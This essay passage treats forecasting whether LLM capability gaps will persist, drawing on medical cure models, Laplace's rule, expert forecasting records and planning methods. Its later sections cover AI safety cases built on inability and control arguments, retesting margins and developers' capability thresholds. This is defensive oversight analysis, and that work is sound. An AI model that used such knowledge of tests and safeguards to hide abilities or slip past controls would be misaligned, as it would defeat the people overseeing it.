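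Growing effort makes a long record of failure weaker evidence that a gap will persist. If the amount of work doubles every year, the first four years contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of effort, and the fifth year alone contains 16. Four years of failure may therefore cover less than half of the attempts made by the end of the fifth year.

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), showed how much a forecast can depend on what counts as an attempt. He estimated the probability of AGI by 2036 using only the start of research in 1956, the effort people had put in, and the lack of success by the end of 2020. His central estimate was 4% when he counted each calendar year as one attempt, 8% when he used growth in researcher-years, and 15% when he used growth in computing power, though the 15% also allows for a later starting date. The number of researchers and the amount of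 computing power were both growing fast, so he expected many attempts before 2036.

After choosing a unit, the forecaster still has to judge which work was relevant. Ten teams repeating a method that has already failed add less evidence than ten teams trying different methods. Companies may also keep their failures secret, which makes t look smaller than it is.

### A similar problem in medicine

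Medical statisticians have used almost the same formula for decades. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, trace it to J. W. Boag, who in 1949 studied how long cancer patients lived after treatment. He assumed that treatment had permanently cured some of them, and that the rest would eventually die of the disease unless something else killed them first. Statisticians call this a mixture cure model:

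share still alive = cured share + (1 − cured share) × share of uncured patients still alive

V. T. Farewell developed the approach in 1982. Sy and Taylor (2000) describe one part of the model as covering whether the event can happen to a person at all, and the other as covering when it happens to those who are susceptible. In technological forecasting, the event is the closing of a gap, so a gap that never closes corresponds to a cured patient. Maller and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a patient who has survived so far is cured. If uncured patients die at a constant rate, it is identical to the formula for gaps.

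In Boag's data on 121 women with breast cancer, the survival curve seems to level off after about 90 months, which suggests that about 30% were cured (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). But one woman died after more than 120 months, so a doctor who had declared every survivor cured at 90 months would have been wrong about her.

The model's best-known weakness is that when a study is too short, nobody can tell a cured patient from one who will relapse later. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call the two cases "observationally indistinguishable" in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*. They cite an analysis of six cancer trials at two dates each, in which early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from later ones, in either direction. In *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*, Silva-Resende, Alvares and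 colleagues (2026) say that estimates of the cured share are often too high because patients who haven't relapsed yet look cured. They add that a visible plateau doesn't prove the remaining patients are cured, since the curve may fall again after the study ends.

One definition treats a patient as cured once the probability of cure reaches 95%. By that standard, a forecaster who starts with q = 0.3 would need 7.6 years of failed effort at h = 0.5, or 38 years at h = 0.1, before calling a gap fundamental. Few claims about LLMs are old enough to meet even the 7.6-year requirement.

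Doctors can estimate both the cured share and the speed of relapse from data on hundreds of patients. A forecaster watching one gap sees only that it is still open, so they have to get q and h from another source.

### Choosing a prior

Forecasters usually estimate q from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. If two of ten comparable limits held, the simple share is 20%, but simple shares are unreliable in small samples. For instance, if none of three limits had held, the share would be 0%, which would imply that no such limit could ever hold.

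Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one imaginary case of each kind. Two out of ten becomes (2 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 3/12, or 25%. The rule follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Given that assumption and these ten cases, there is a 90% chance that the true share lies between about 8% and 47%, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

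The choice of class often matters more than the arithmetic. Four of the nine historical limits compared earlier still hold, which gives 5/11, or 45%. Of the seven whose arguments depended on the materials, methods or prices of the time, two still hold, which gives 3/9, or 33%. Another possible class is the three specific claims that language models would fail at simple sums, at predicting what happens to an object on a moving table, and at reasoning as they grew. None held, which gives 1/5, or 20%.

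A forecaster could defend using any of the three classes for a new claim about LLMs. After four years without success at h = 0.5, a prior of 20% becomes 65% and a prior of 45% becomes 86%, so the evidence narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. These figures only illustrate the method, because they come from famous cases, which are a biased sample. As in short medical studies, the follow-up may also be too brief, so some limits counted as having held may just not have fallen yet.

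Davidson found the same sensitivity in his work on AGI. Laplace's rule, applied year by year from 1956, gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. He rejected this because the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, whether an attempt lasts a day or thirty years. He chose a first-year probability by considering classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which gave results from 1% to 9% when he counted calendar years. He got 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, after combining different ways of counting attempts and assigning some probability to AGI being impossible.

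In his model, a long run of failure also lowers the forecast only a little if quick success was unlikely from the start. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300, the chance of success within the next 16 years is 5.1% at the start and still 4.2% after 65 years of failure.

### Limits that share a cause

Laplace's rule treats each case as separate evidence, but many limits persist or disappear together. An LLM with no direct access to the letters in its tokens may fail at counting letters, spelling words backwards and solving anagrams. A forecaster could count these as three limits, and later as three limits overcome, even though writing the word out letter by letter helps with all of them.

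Suppose that eight of the ten limits in the example fell, but five of them fell because of the same advance. That leaves six independent cases, two of which held, so Laplace's rule gives a 3/8 chance (38%) that the next limit holds, instead of 25%. Shared causes matter for open gaps too. If learning on the job, running a business for a year and managing a long research project all depend on better memory, one discovery could close all three gaps. Until then, the fact that all three remain open is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

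### What the earlier tests add

Persistence is only one kind of evidence, and the others are easiest to add using odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The forecaster multiplies the odds that the gap is lasting by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the gap is lasting divided by its probability if the gap is temporary. A ratio above 1 favours a lasting gap, and one below 1 a temporary gap.

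The probabilities in this table are judgements made for illustration, not measurements.

| Evidence | Probability if lasting | Probability if temporary | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that covers the whole class of systems | 40% | 2% | 20 | 87% |
| A plateau while effort is rising | 60% | 20% | 3 | 50% |
| Partial success with tools | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 10% |
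| A fair retest in which most of the failure disappears | 5% | 50% | 1/10 | 3% |

A correct proof about exactly the right task and systems would raise the probability to 100%. The ratio is only 20 because the proof may contain a mistake or, more often, may be wrongly applied to real systems. If the proof covers a narrower class than the claim, as the theorems about single-layer perceptrons did, its ratio should be close to 1.

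Partial success with tools is evidence about systems that have those tools, but much weaker evidence about the model without them. The forecaster therefore has to decide which of the two the claim is about before choosing a likelihood ratio. A retest like the one that removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles deserves a strong ratio because it removes the original reason for believing in the limit.

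A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if they come from separate evidence. Four years of failure at h = 0.5 give a likelihood ratio of e², or about 7.4. A forecaster who then adds a factor of 3 for the plateau during those same four years is counting the failures twice. Nobody can measure the plateau's ratio well, so it also helps to try different values. If the ratio were 2 instead of 3, the posterior would be 40%, and if it were 5, it would be 63%. A plan that works at 40% but fails at 63% depends on which value is right.

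### After a gap closes

When a system from the named class genuinely succeeds at the task, the probability that the gap is lasting falls to zero. For an unrelated gap, the success adds one closed gap to the reference class. If two of ten gaps in that class had lasted, the count becomes two of eleven, and Laplace's rule lowers the probability that the unrelated gap is lasting only from 25% to 23%. If the same weakness caused both gaps, the other may also be close to closing.

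How much to update also depends on how surprising the success was. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies predictions, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

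Anyone who had held those views since 2022 had to change them a great deal. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that people learned little from the medals themselves. Both systems solved the same five of the six problems, and those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A forecaster who had followed the field closely should have made most of that change before the contest, when systems first solved problems as hard as those five.

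### Moving the line

Carlini says that when models cross a supposed limit, people often reply that it was the wrong limit and that a new one is the real one. He accepts that they may be right this time. Sometimes the old test was poor, as with the clues hidden in the Winograd schemas.

A critic who replaces a test after a machine passes it should explain what was wrong with the old test in a way that others can check, and propose a new one that a machine could pass. The critic should also have been willing to make the same complaint if the machine had failed, so someone who would have cited a low score as proof of a limit can't dismiss a high score as meaningless.

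A pass is still evidence even when a critic rightly complains that the test is flawed. Suppose the critic is 80% sure that models lack common sense. A model without common sense would pass the test 30% of the time by using clues, while a model with it would pass 90% of the time. After a pass, the odds that models lack common sense fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, so the critic should be 57% sure. The critic can still expect the next test to expose the limit, but with less confidence. A critic whose confidence never falls, however many tests the models pass, is evading the evidence.

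### Naming the line in advance

People find it easier to be honest about this if they have written something down. Carlini suggests that they record the minimum demonstration that would impress them and look at it again after a year or two. It has to be the minimum, because a critic who names something that would convince everyone, such as solving the most famous open problem in computer science, commits to almost nothing.

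His own experience explains the advice. Around 2021 he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next token would never produce an internal model of the world, or text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. LLMs then became far more capable than he had expected, and he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind. In 2025 he offered to write a paper with anyone who could name a set of tasks that were trivial for people and that no model would solve in the near future. He gave the models about a 70% chance of succeeding. He was about to start work at Anthropic, so readers may want to allow for his interest, although the test he offered could prove him wrong.

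He also lists some lines that other people might choose. "LLMs can't learn a new board game from its rules" is a good one because someone can test it by setting the task. "LLMs can't generate new knowledge" is harder to use. As he points out, new ideas are often old ideas applied to a different problem, so two people could disagree about whether a given result crossed the line.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville reversed his view more recently. In 2025 he wrote that the best LLMs still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that this was probably true at the time but that the models are now close. He had doubted them partly because they seemed poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge, and he dropped that reason after they solved important open problems in mathematics.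 He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he is not a neutral judge. But he had specified a task and a standard of comparison in his earlier claim, so he and his readers could see when it stopped being true.

A forecaster who commits to changing their forecast if a system reaches some threshold should also say how it will change if none does. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that LLM-based systems can't replace experienced office workers, would drop to 20% if such a system learned a single unfamiliar job within two years, and gives that a 25% chance. Two years without such a success must then raise their probability to about 73%, because the two possible results, weighted by their chances, must average out to the starting point (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 73% ≈ 60%). Likewise, an optimist who would become more confident after a success must become at least a little less confident after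 two years without one.

### What experts expected from AI

Forecasters' recent record suggests that many assumed too low a hazard rate for gaps that benchmarks measure. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, industry specialists and superforecasters how well the best model would do in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

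A spring 2026 survey asked experts about METR's 80% time horizon. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

The 2022 tournament had shown the same tendency. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

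Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions along with other people's. He had expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% that September. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so early progress can look negligible when measured in percentage points.

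Forecasters who noticed these errors changed their views slightly. In 2025, the institute had asked its panel to rate AI's technological impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Nine months later, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

### How far to correct

Technology can also move more slowly than experts expect. The people in the 2022 tournament were much too optimistic in their forecasts about clean energy.

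| Question | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems solved, 2026 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

Some predictions about AI were too fast as well. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, included many figures that could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, and in July they raised this to about 75%. Todd points out that the same scenario underestimated revenue. It put the leading AI company's yearly revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's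 was around $65 billion. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Benchmark scores can rise well before the changes that people expect them to bring.

There are also fewer benchmark surprises than there seem to be. GPT-5.2's 33% was 5 problems out of 15. Four earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added only two, according to a note at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's post. If forecasters underestimated one common cause, such as training with rewards, their errors on mathematics, programming and time horizons are partly the same error repeated.

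In the tournament, extending the current trend did at least as well as the forecasters, even when the institute combined their answers. A sensible correction is therefore to start from the recent trend on the relevant measure and depart from it, in either direction, only for a specific reason.

Raising h also makes a gap that has already survived serious effort more likely to be lasting, which optimists may not expect. Suppose a forecaster with q = 0.3 had assumed h = 0.25 and decides, after seeing so many benchmarks beaten, that 0.5 is more realistic. A new gap now seems likely to close sooner. But for a gap that has survived four years of serious effort, the probability that it is lasting rises from 54% to 76%, because a temporary gap would be less likely to have survived that long at the higher rate.

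## How should one plan when the answer is uncertain?

A plan depends on how likely a gap is to remain on a particular date and on the consequences of being wrong, so a planner rarely needs to decide whether the gap is fundamental.

Suppose a city council wants an AI system to handle planning applications from January 2028. Applications take months, and current systems don't learn on the job, so they don't retain what officers tell them about local rules. As a workaround, the council can pay $400,000 for a database of past rulings and a small team to maintain it. If it launches without the workaround and AI systems still can't learn on the job, delays and wrong decisions will cost it $1 million.

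Let p be the chance that the gap is still open at the launch. Building the workaround costs 4 whatever happens, and not building it costs 10p on average. The council should therefore build it if p is above 4/10, or 40%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the workaround divided by the cost of the uncovered gap.

Forecasters who disagree about whether a limit is permanent may still agree about this decision. In the earlier example, the two forecasters put the chance that the gap would last two more years at 85% and 89%, so both would build.

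### Paying to find out

The council could also pay 1 for a trial. Suppose a supplier offers early access to the system it will sell in 2028, and officers test it on old applications. Assume for now that the trial shows for certain whether the gap will be open at the launch, and leaves enough time to build the workaround. The council then pays 1 for the trial and another 4 only if it needs the workaround, so the average cost is 1 + 4p.

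| Chance that the gap stays open | Build now | Don't build | Run the trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 85% | 4 | 8.5 | 4.4 |

The trial is the cheapest choice when p is between 17% and 75%. Outside that range, the council is already sure enough of the answer that the trial isn't worth its cost.

Delay and unreliable results make waiting less attractive. If the council had to rush the workaround after the trial and pay 6 for it, the trial would be the best choice only when p is between 25% and 50%. If the trial gave the wrong result 20% of the time, it would cost 4 on average at p = 50% even without the rush, which is no better than building at once.

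A council that doesn't trust any estimate of p can compare each choice with the one that would have been best in hindsight. Not building costs 6 more than the best choice if the gap stays open, and building wastes 4 if it closes, but a reliable trial is never more than 1 worse than the best choice. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes a method that does this on a large scale, using computers to test plans against many possible futures instead of predicting one.

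### Roadmaps and the red brick wall

The council can only wait to see whether suppliers close the gap, but an industry may be able to close it through its own research. In 1992, the American chip industry began publishing a shared 15-year forecast of its needs, and the industries of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. More than 800 experts worked on the 2001 edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS).

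A central committee first set yearly targets, largely by extending the historical rate of improvement. For memory chips, it wanted half the distance between neighbouring lines to fall from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 22 in 2016. Specialist groups then worked out what each target required in their own field, such as lithography or testing. They marked a requirement white if manufacturers were already refining a solution, yellow if manufacturers only knew of one, and red if nobody knew of one that factories could use. The industry called the red area the "Red Brick Wall" and used it to direct companies' shared research. Each new edition updated the colours.

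The 1999 edition warned of a wall at 100 nanometres by 2005, and the 2001 edition warned that the industry might reach it as early as 2003. One problem was that the insulation beneath a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off, had become thinner than 2 nanometres and leaked current. ITRS expected chipmakers to need a new insulator by about 2005 and thought a new shape of transistor might enter production by about 2007. Intel began selling chips with a new insulator in 2007 and chips with a new transistor shape in 2012. Both came later than expected, but the industry got past 100 nanometres and made 45-nanometre features by 2010, as the roadmap had planned.

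The ITRS distinguished two kinds of red target. Some would probably be met, perhaps late, although nobody yet had a convincing solution. Others would never be met, because progress would end or a workaround would make them irrelevant. Funding research makes sense for the first kind, but the second needs a different plan. Clock speed, which the roadmap listed among the trends that shrinking features had made possible, turned out to be closer to the second kind, with multiple processors as the workaround.

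The method works best when an industry agrees on measurable targets. Even then, ITRS complained that some readers treated every number as certain, whatever its colour. AI has no comparable roadmap. AISI's list of limitations suggests signs of progress to look for, such as journals accepting papers written by AI, but it sets no yearly targets and doesn't divide up the research.

### Backing the successor without switching

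The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS) also recommended working on the existing technology and its possible successors at the same time. The 2001 edition projected that new materials would extend CMOS, the standard type of chip circuit, for another five to ten years, and called for researchers to identify and test alternatives during that time. The 2005 edition gave the alternatives their own chapter, even though it projected that CMOS would remain the industry's main technology beyond 2020. Nearly all processors do still use CMOS, as the 2005 edition forecast.

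Such parallel bets are affordable because early research costs much less than production. Suppose factories for a successor cost 50 and a company builds them ten years too early. At 7% interest, they will have cost about 98 by the time the company needs them. Ten years of research at 1 a year comes to about 14 on the same basis. Factories built early may also contain the wrong machines. Companies began investing in X-ray lithography before 1970, according to Henderson. IBM spent a billion dollars on it, but it didn't replace optical machines.

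Starting the research too late is also risky. ITRS pointed out that the research behind silicon chips began in the 1940s, about two decades before the industry took off. A sensible company therefore funds research early but waits to build production capacity until the successor performs better on the tasks its customers need.

### Planning around assumptions

Roadmaps and parallel bets both require the planner to know which gap to watch, and assumption-based planning helps to find it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the method for the US Army, whose planners had been projecting a likely future from current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps.

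1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including unstated ones, and pick out those whose failure would force a major change.
2. Find the assumptions that a plausible event could break within the planning period. Planners should ask what could happen, without trying to predict what will.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger.
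4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, or to fail if the planners would prefer that.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Planners find these by imagining in detail a world where the assumption has already failed.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps with the example of a dinner date. Someone with an unreliable car can have it repaired, which is a shaping action, or ask to borrow a neighbour's car if their own breaks down, which is a hedge.

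The oil company Shell was considering an expensive platform for North Sea gas, on the assumption that gas prices would stay high. Its planners imagined a Soviet Union that opened up to the West and sold Europe much more cheap gas, and they identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of the people who might lead such a change. Shell hedged by cutting the platform's cost and by not overpaying for oil fields. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months before. Dewar and colleagues took this story from a book by Peter Schwartz, who had worked on Shell's scenarios. Such books are more likely to include successes than failures. Dewar and colleagues also admit that no short-term test can prove a planning method works.

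Suppose the council's trial goes well and it decides to launch without the workaround. Its main assumptions might look like this.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final system will learn local rules as well as the trial version did | Its score on a monthly test with new applications | Make payment depend on the score | Design the database now, but don't fill it |
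| The supplier will keep its price affordable | Price rises for other councils | Sign a five-year contract | Keep records in a format that other systems can read |
| Experienced officers will stay until the system works | Resignations | Offer a retention bonus | Have officers write down important rulings |

A signpost has to be clear and hard to fake. A supplier's demonstration is a poor signpost because the supplier chooses the examples. The monthly test is a better one if officers write it and keep it secret.

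The council can delay an action if it will still have time to take it later. To judge this, Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be a warning before an assumption fails, and whether it will come early enough to act. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the organisation can still act in time after the failure. If the monthly test gives three months' warning and filling the database takes two months, the database can wait. If training new officers takes nine months, that warning is too short, so the council should act now to persuade its experienced officers to stay.

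### When safety depends on a gap

The council loses money if a gap stays open. An AI developer may have the opposite problem, because its product may be safe only as long as the model can't do something dangerous.

Developers can set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: inability (the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions), control (safeguards would stop it from causing one), trustworthiness (it could cause harm but reliably won't) and deference (a credible AI adviser judges it safe).

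To make an inability argument, a team first works out how an attacker, or the model itself, might cause the harm. It then designs safe proxy tasks that anything capable of the harm should be able to do. For example, a model that can't find weaknesses in a login system, even when given the relevant information, probably can't break into a laboratory's servers. The team trains the model on examples of people doing these tasks, in case it has a hidden ability. If the model still fails, the team has to argue that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that real attackers won't find a much better method.

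Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked this out for cyberattacks. In one example, they consider whether a model would let someone without technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. They also list defeaters, reasons the argument might fail even if the test results are correct. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a checklist that includes looking for evidence against the safety claim and lowering one's confidence if similar tests have missed an ability.

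An inability argument that was correct when the developer made it can later become wrong. Users may find better prompts and tools, the developer may retrain the model, and attackers may change their methods. Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of argument as potentially strong but expected it to stop working for very capable systems. A system that could automate half of all mental work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that developers would rely on inability at first and need other arguments later.

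### How often to retest

Two things protect a developer as models improve: a margin of safety, which is the distance between what a model can do and what would be dangerous, and regular retesting. The faster the progress, the more of both it needs. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the margin at each test should be at least:

margin = 2^((time to next test + time to install safeguards) / doubling time)

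Suppose the dangerous task would take a skilled person 32 hours, and the developer's best model can complete similar tasks that would take that person up to 4 hours. The margin is then a factor of 8. The table shows the margin a developer needs if installing safeguards takes six months.

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
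| 4 months | 4.8 times | 23 times |

A factor of 8 is enough for yearly tests at the slower rate, which AISI used in its list of limitations, but far too small at the faster one. By May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. A developer that hadn't changed its testing schedule would have lost much of its protection even if its own test results had stayed the same.

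The formula gives a minimum, because a new model may bring several doublings at once and tests may underestimate what a model can do. Attackers can also try many times. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, so a 50% time horizon is a poor measure of what is dangerous.

For a model already on the market, the developer should estimate how quickly users' tools and methods are improving, since the model itself may not change. The margin should be largest if the developer has published the model's parameters. As Goemans and colleagues point out, nobody can effectively withdraw such a model, because people will have copied it.

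Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, combined testing and margins in this way. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective computing power grew fourfold, and to keep a sixfold margin so that training could safely continue during the tests. It also promised to test every three months to catch gains from better tools and further training. Most of the cheap additions in the 2023 survey had compute-equivalent gains above 5, so two of them together could easily use up the sixfold margin.

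### From High to Critical in seven months

Many developers' safety policies now set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

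The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* explains that OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026 as a precaution. This was the first launch it had treated as High in this area. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would be Critical, and *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. If a developer had reviewed its safety case in February and planned the next review for a year later, that review would have come five months after the September confirmation.

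Two of OpenAI's decisions came seven months apart, so a regulator can learn that an inability argument may need replacing within months. The gap doesn't measure how fast the models improved. GPT-5.3-Codex may not have fully met the definition of High, in which case the real interval was shorter. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities, so its safety argument now depends on control.

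A threshold protects people only if the developer acts when a model reaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a version based on regular risk reports. According to Semafor, the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over competitors. A regulator that relies on a company's thresholds should therefore check what the company has promised to do and whether it can change that promise later.

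### The same forecast, different plans

Suppose a council and a developer are each 95% sure that a certain gap will stay open for the next year. The council should build its workaround, because 95% is above its threshold of 40%. The developer should install safeguards, which cost 4, because an attack made possible by the model would cost 1,000. Safeguards are worth installing if the chance that the gap closes is above 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and that chance is 5%. The same forecast therefore leads the council to plan as if the gap will last and the developer to plan as if it will close.

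The 5% probability doesn't justify every precaution. If keeping the model off the market would cost 100, the threshold for doing so is 10%, so the developer should release it with safeguards. Someone who puts the loss from an attack at 10,000 would have a threshold of 1% and would withhold the model. People who argue about such a decision may disagree about how bad the harm would be while thinking they disagree about what AI will be able to do.

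Aviation regulators make such decisions using a table with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. The more severe an outcome is, the less likely it has to be for them to accept the risk. Clymer and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use. Nobody can yet estimate such small probabilities reliably from tests of AI models, so Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold instead.

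### Nobody can hedge everything

A plan may have dozens of weak assumptions, and even ten can fail in 1,023 different combinations, so preparing for every combination is impossible. Dewar and colleagues therefore recommend treating each failure separately, unless there is clear reason to think that two together would be much worse. They rank assumptions by risk, roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by its chance of failing, and first plan responses where the work is small relative to the risk.

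The council can use similar arithmetic to choose its hedges. In this table, the saving is how much better off the council would be with the hedge if the assumption failed.

| Hedge | Cost | Chance of failure | Saving if it fails | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records that other systems can read | 0.2 | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Written record of officers' rulings | 0.5 | 40% | 4 | 1.6 |
| Complete second system | 5 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

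The first two hedges cost 0.7 together and save 2.5 on average, while the second system costs ten times what it saves. The council can afford to hedge because it doesn't buy the second system. Readable records are worth more than the table shows because they would also help if the supplier went bankrupt or a rival closed the gap first.

Ranking by risk can fail when planners dismiss an unlikely event too early. Dewar describes American officers in 1940 who refused to consider the suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii. Dewar and colleagues warn planners against shortening the list too soon, since the end of the Soviet threat in Europe also once seemed unlikely. If a risk doesn't justify a hedge, a cheap signpost is often enough, as long as its warning would leave time to act. If the harm would be catastrophic and come without warning, even a 1% chance may justify an expensive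 hedge, and an organisation that can't afford one should consider a different plan.
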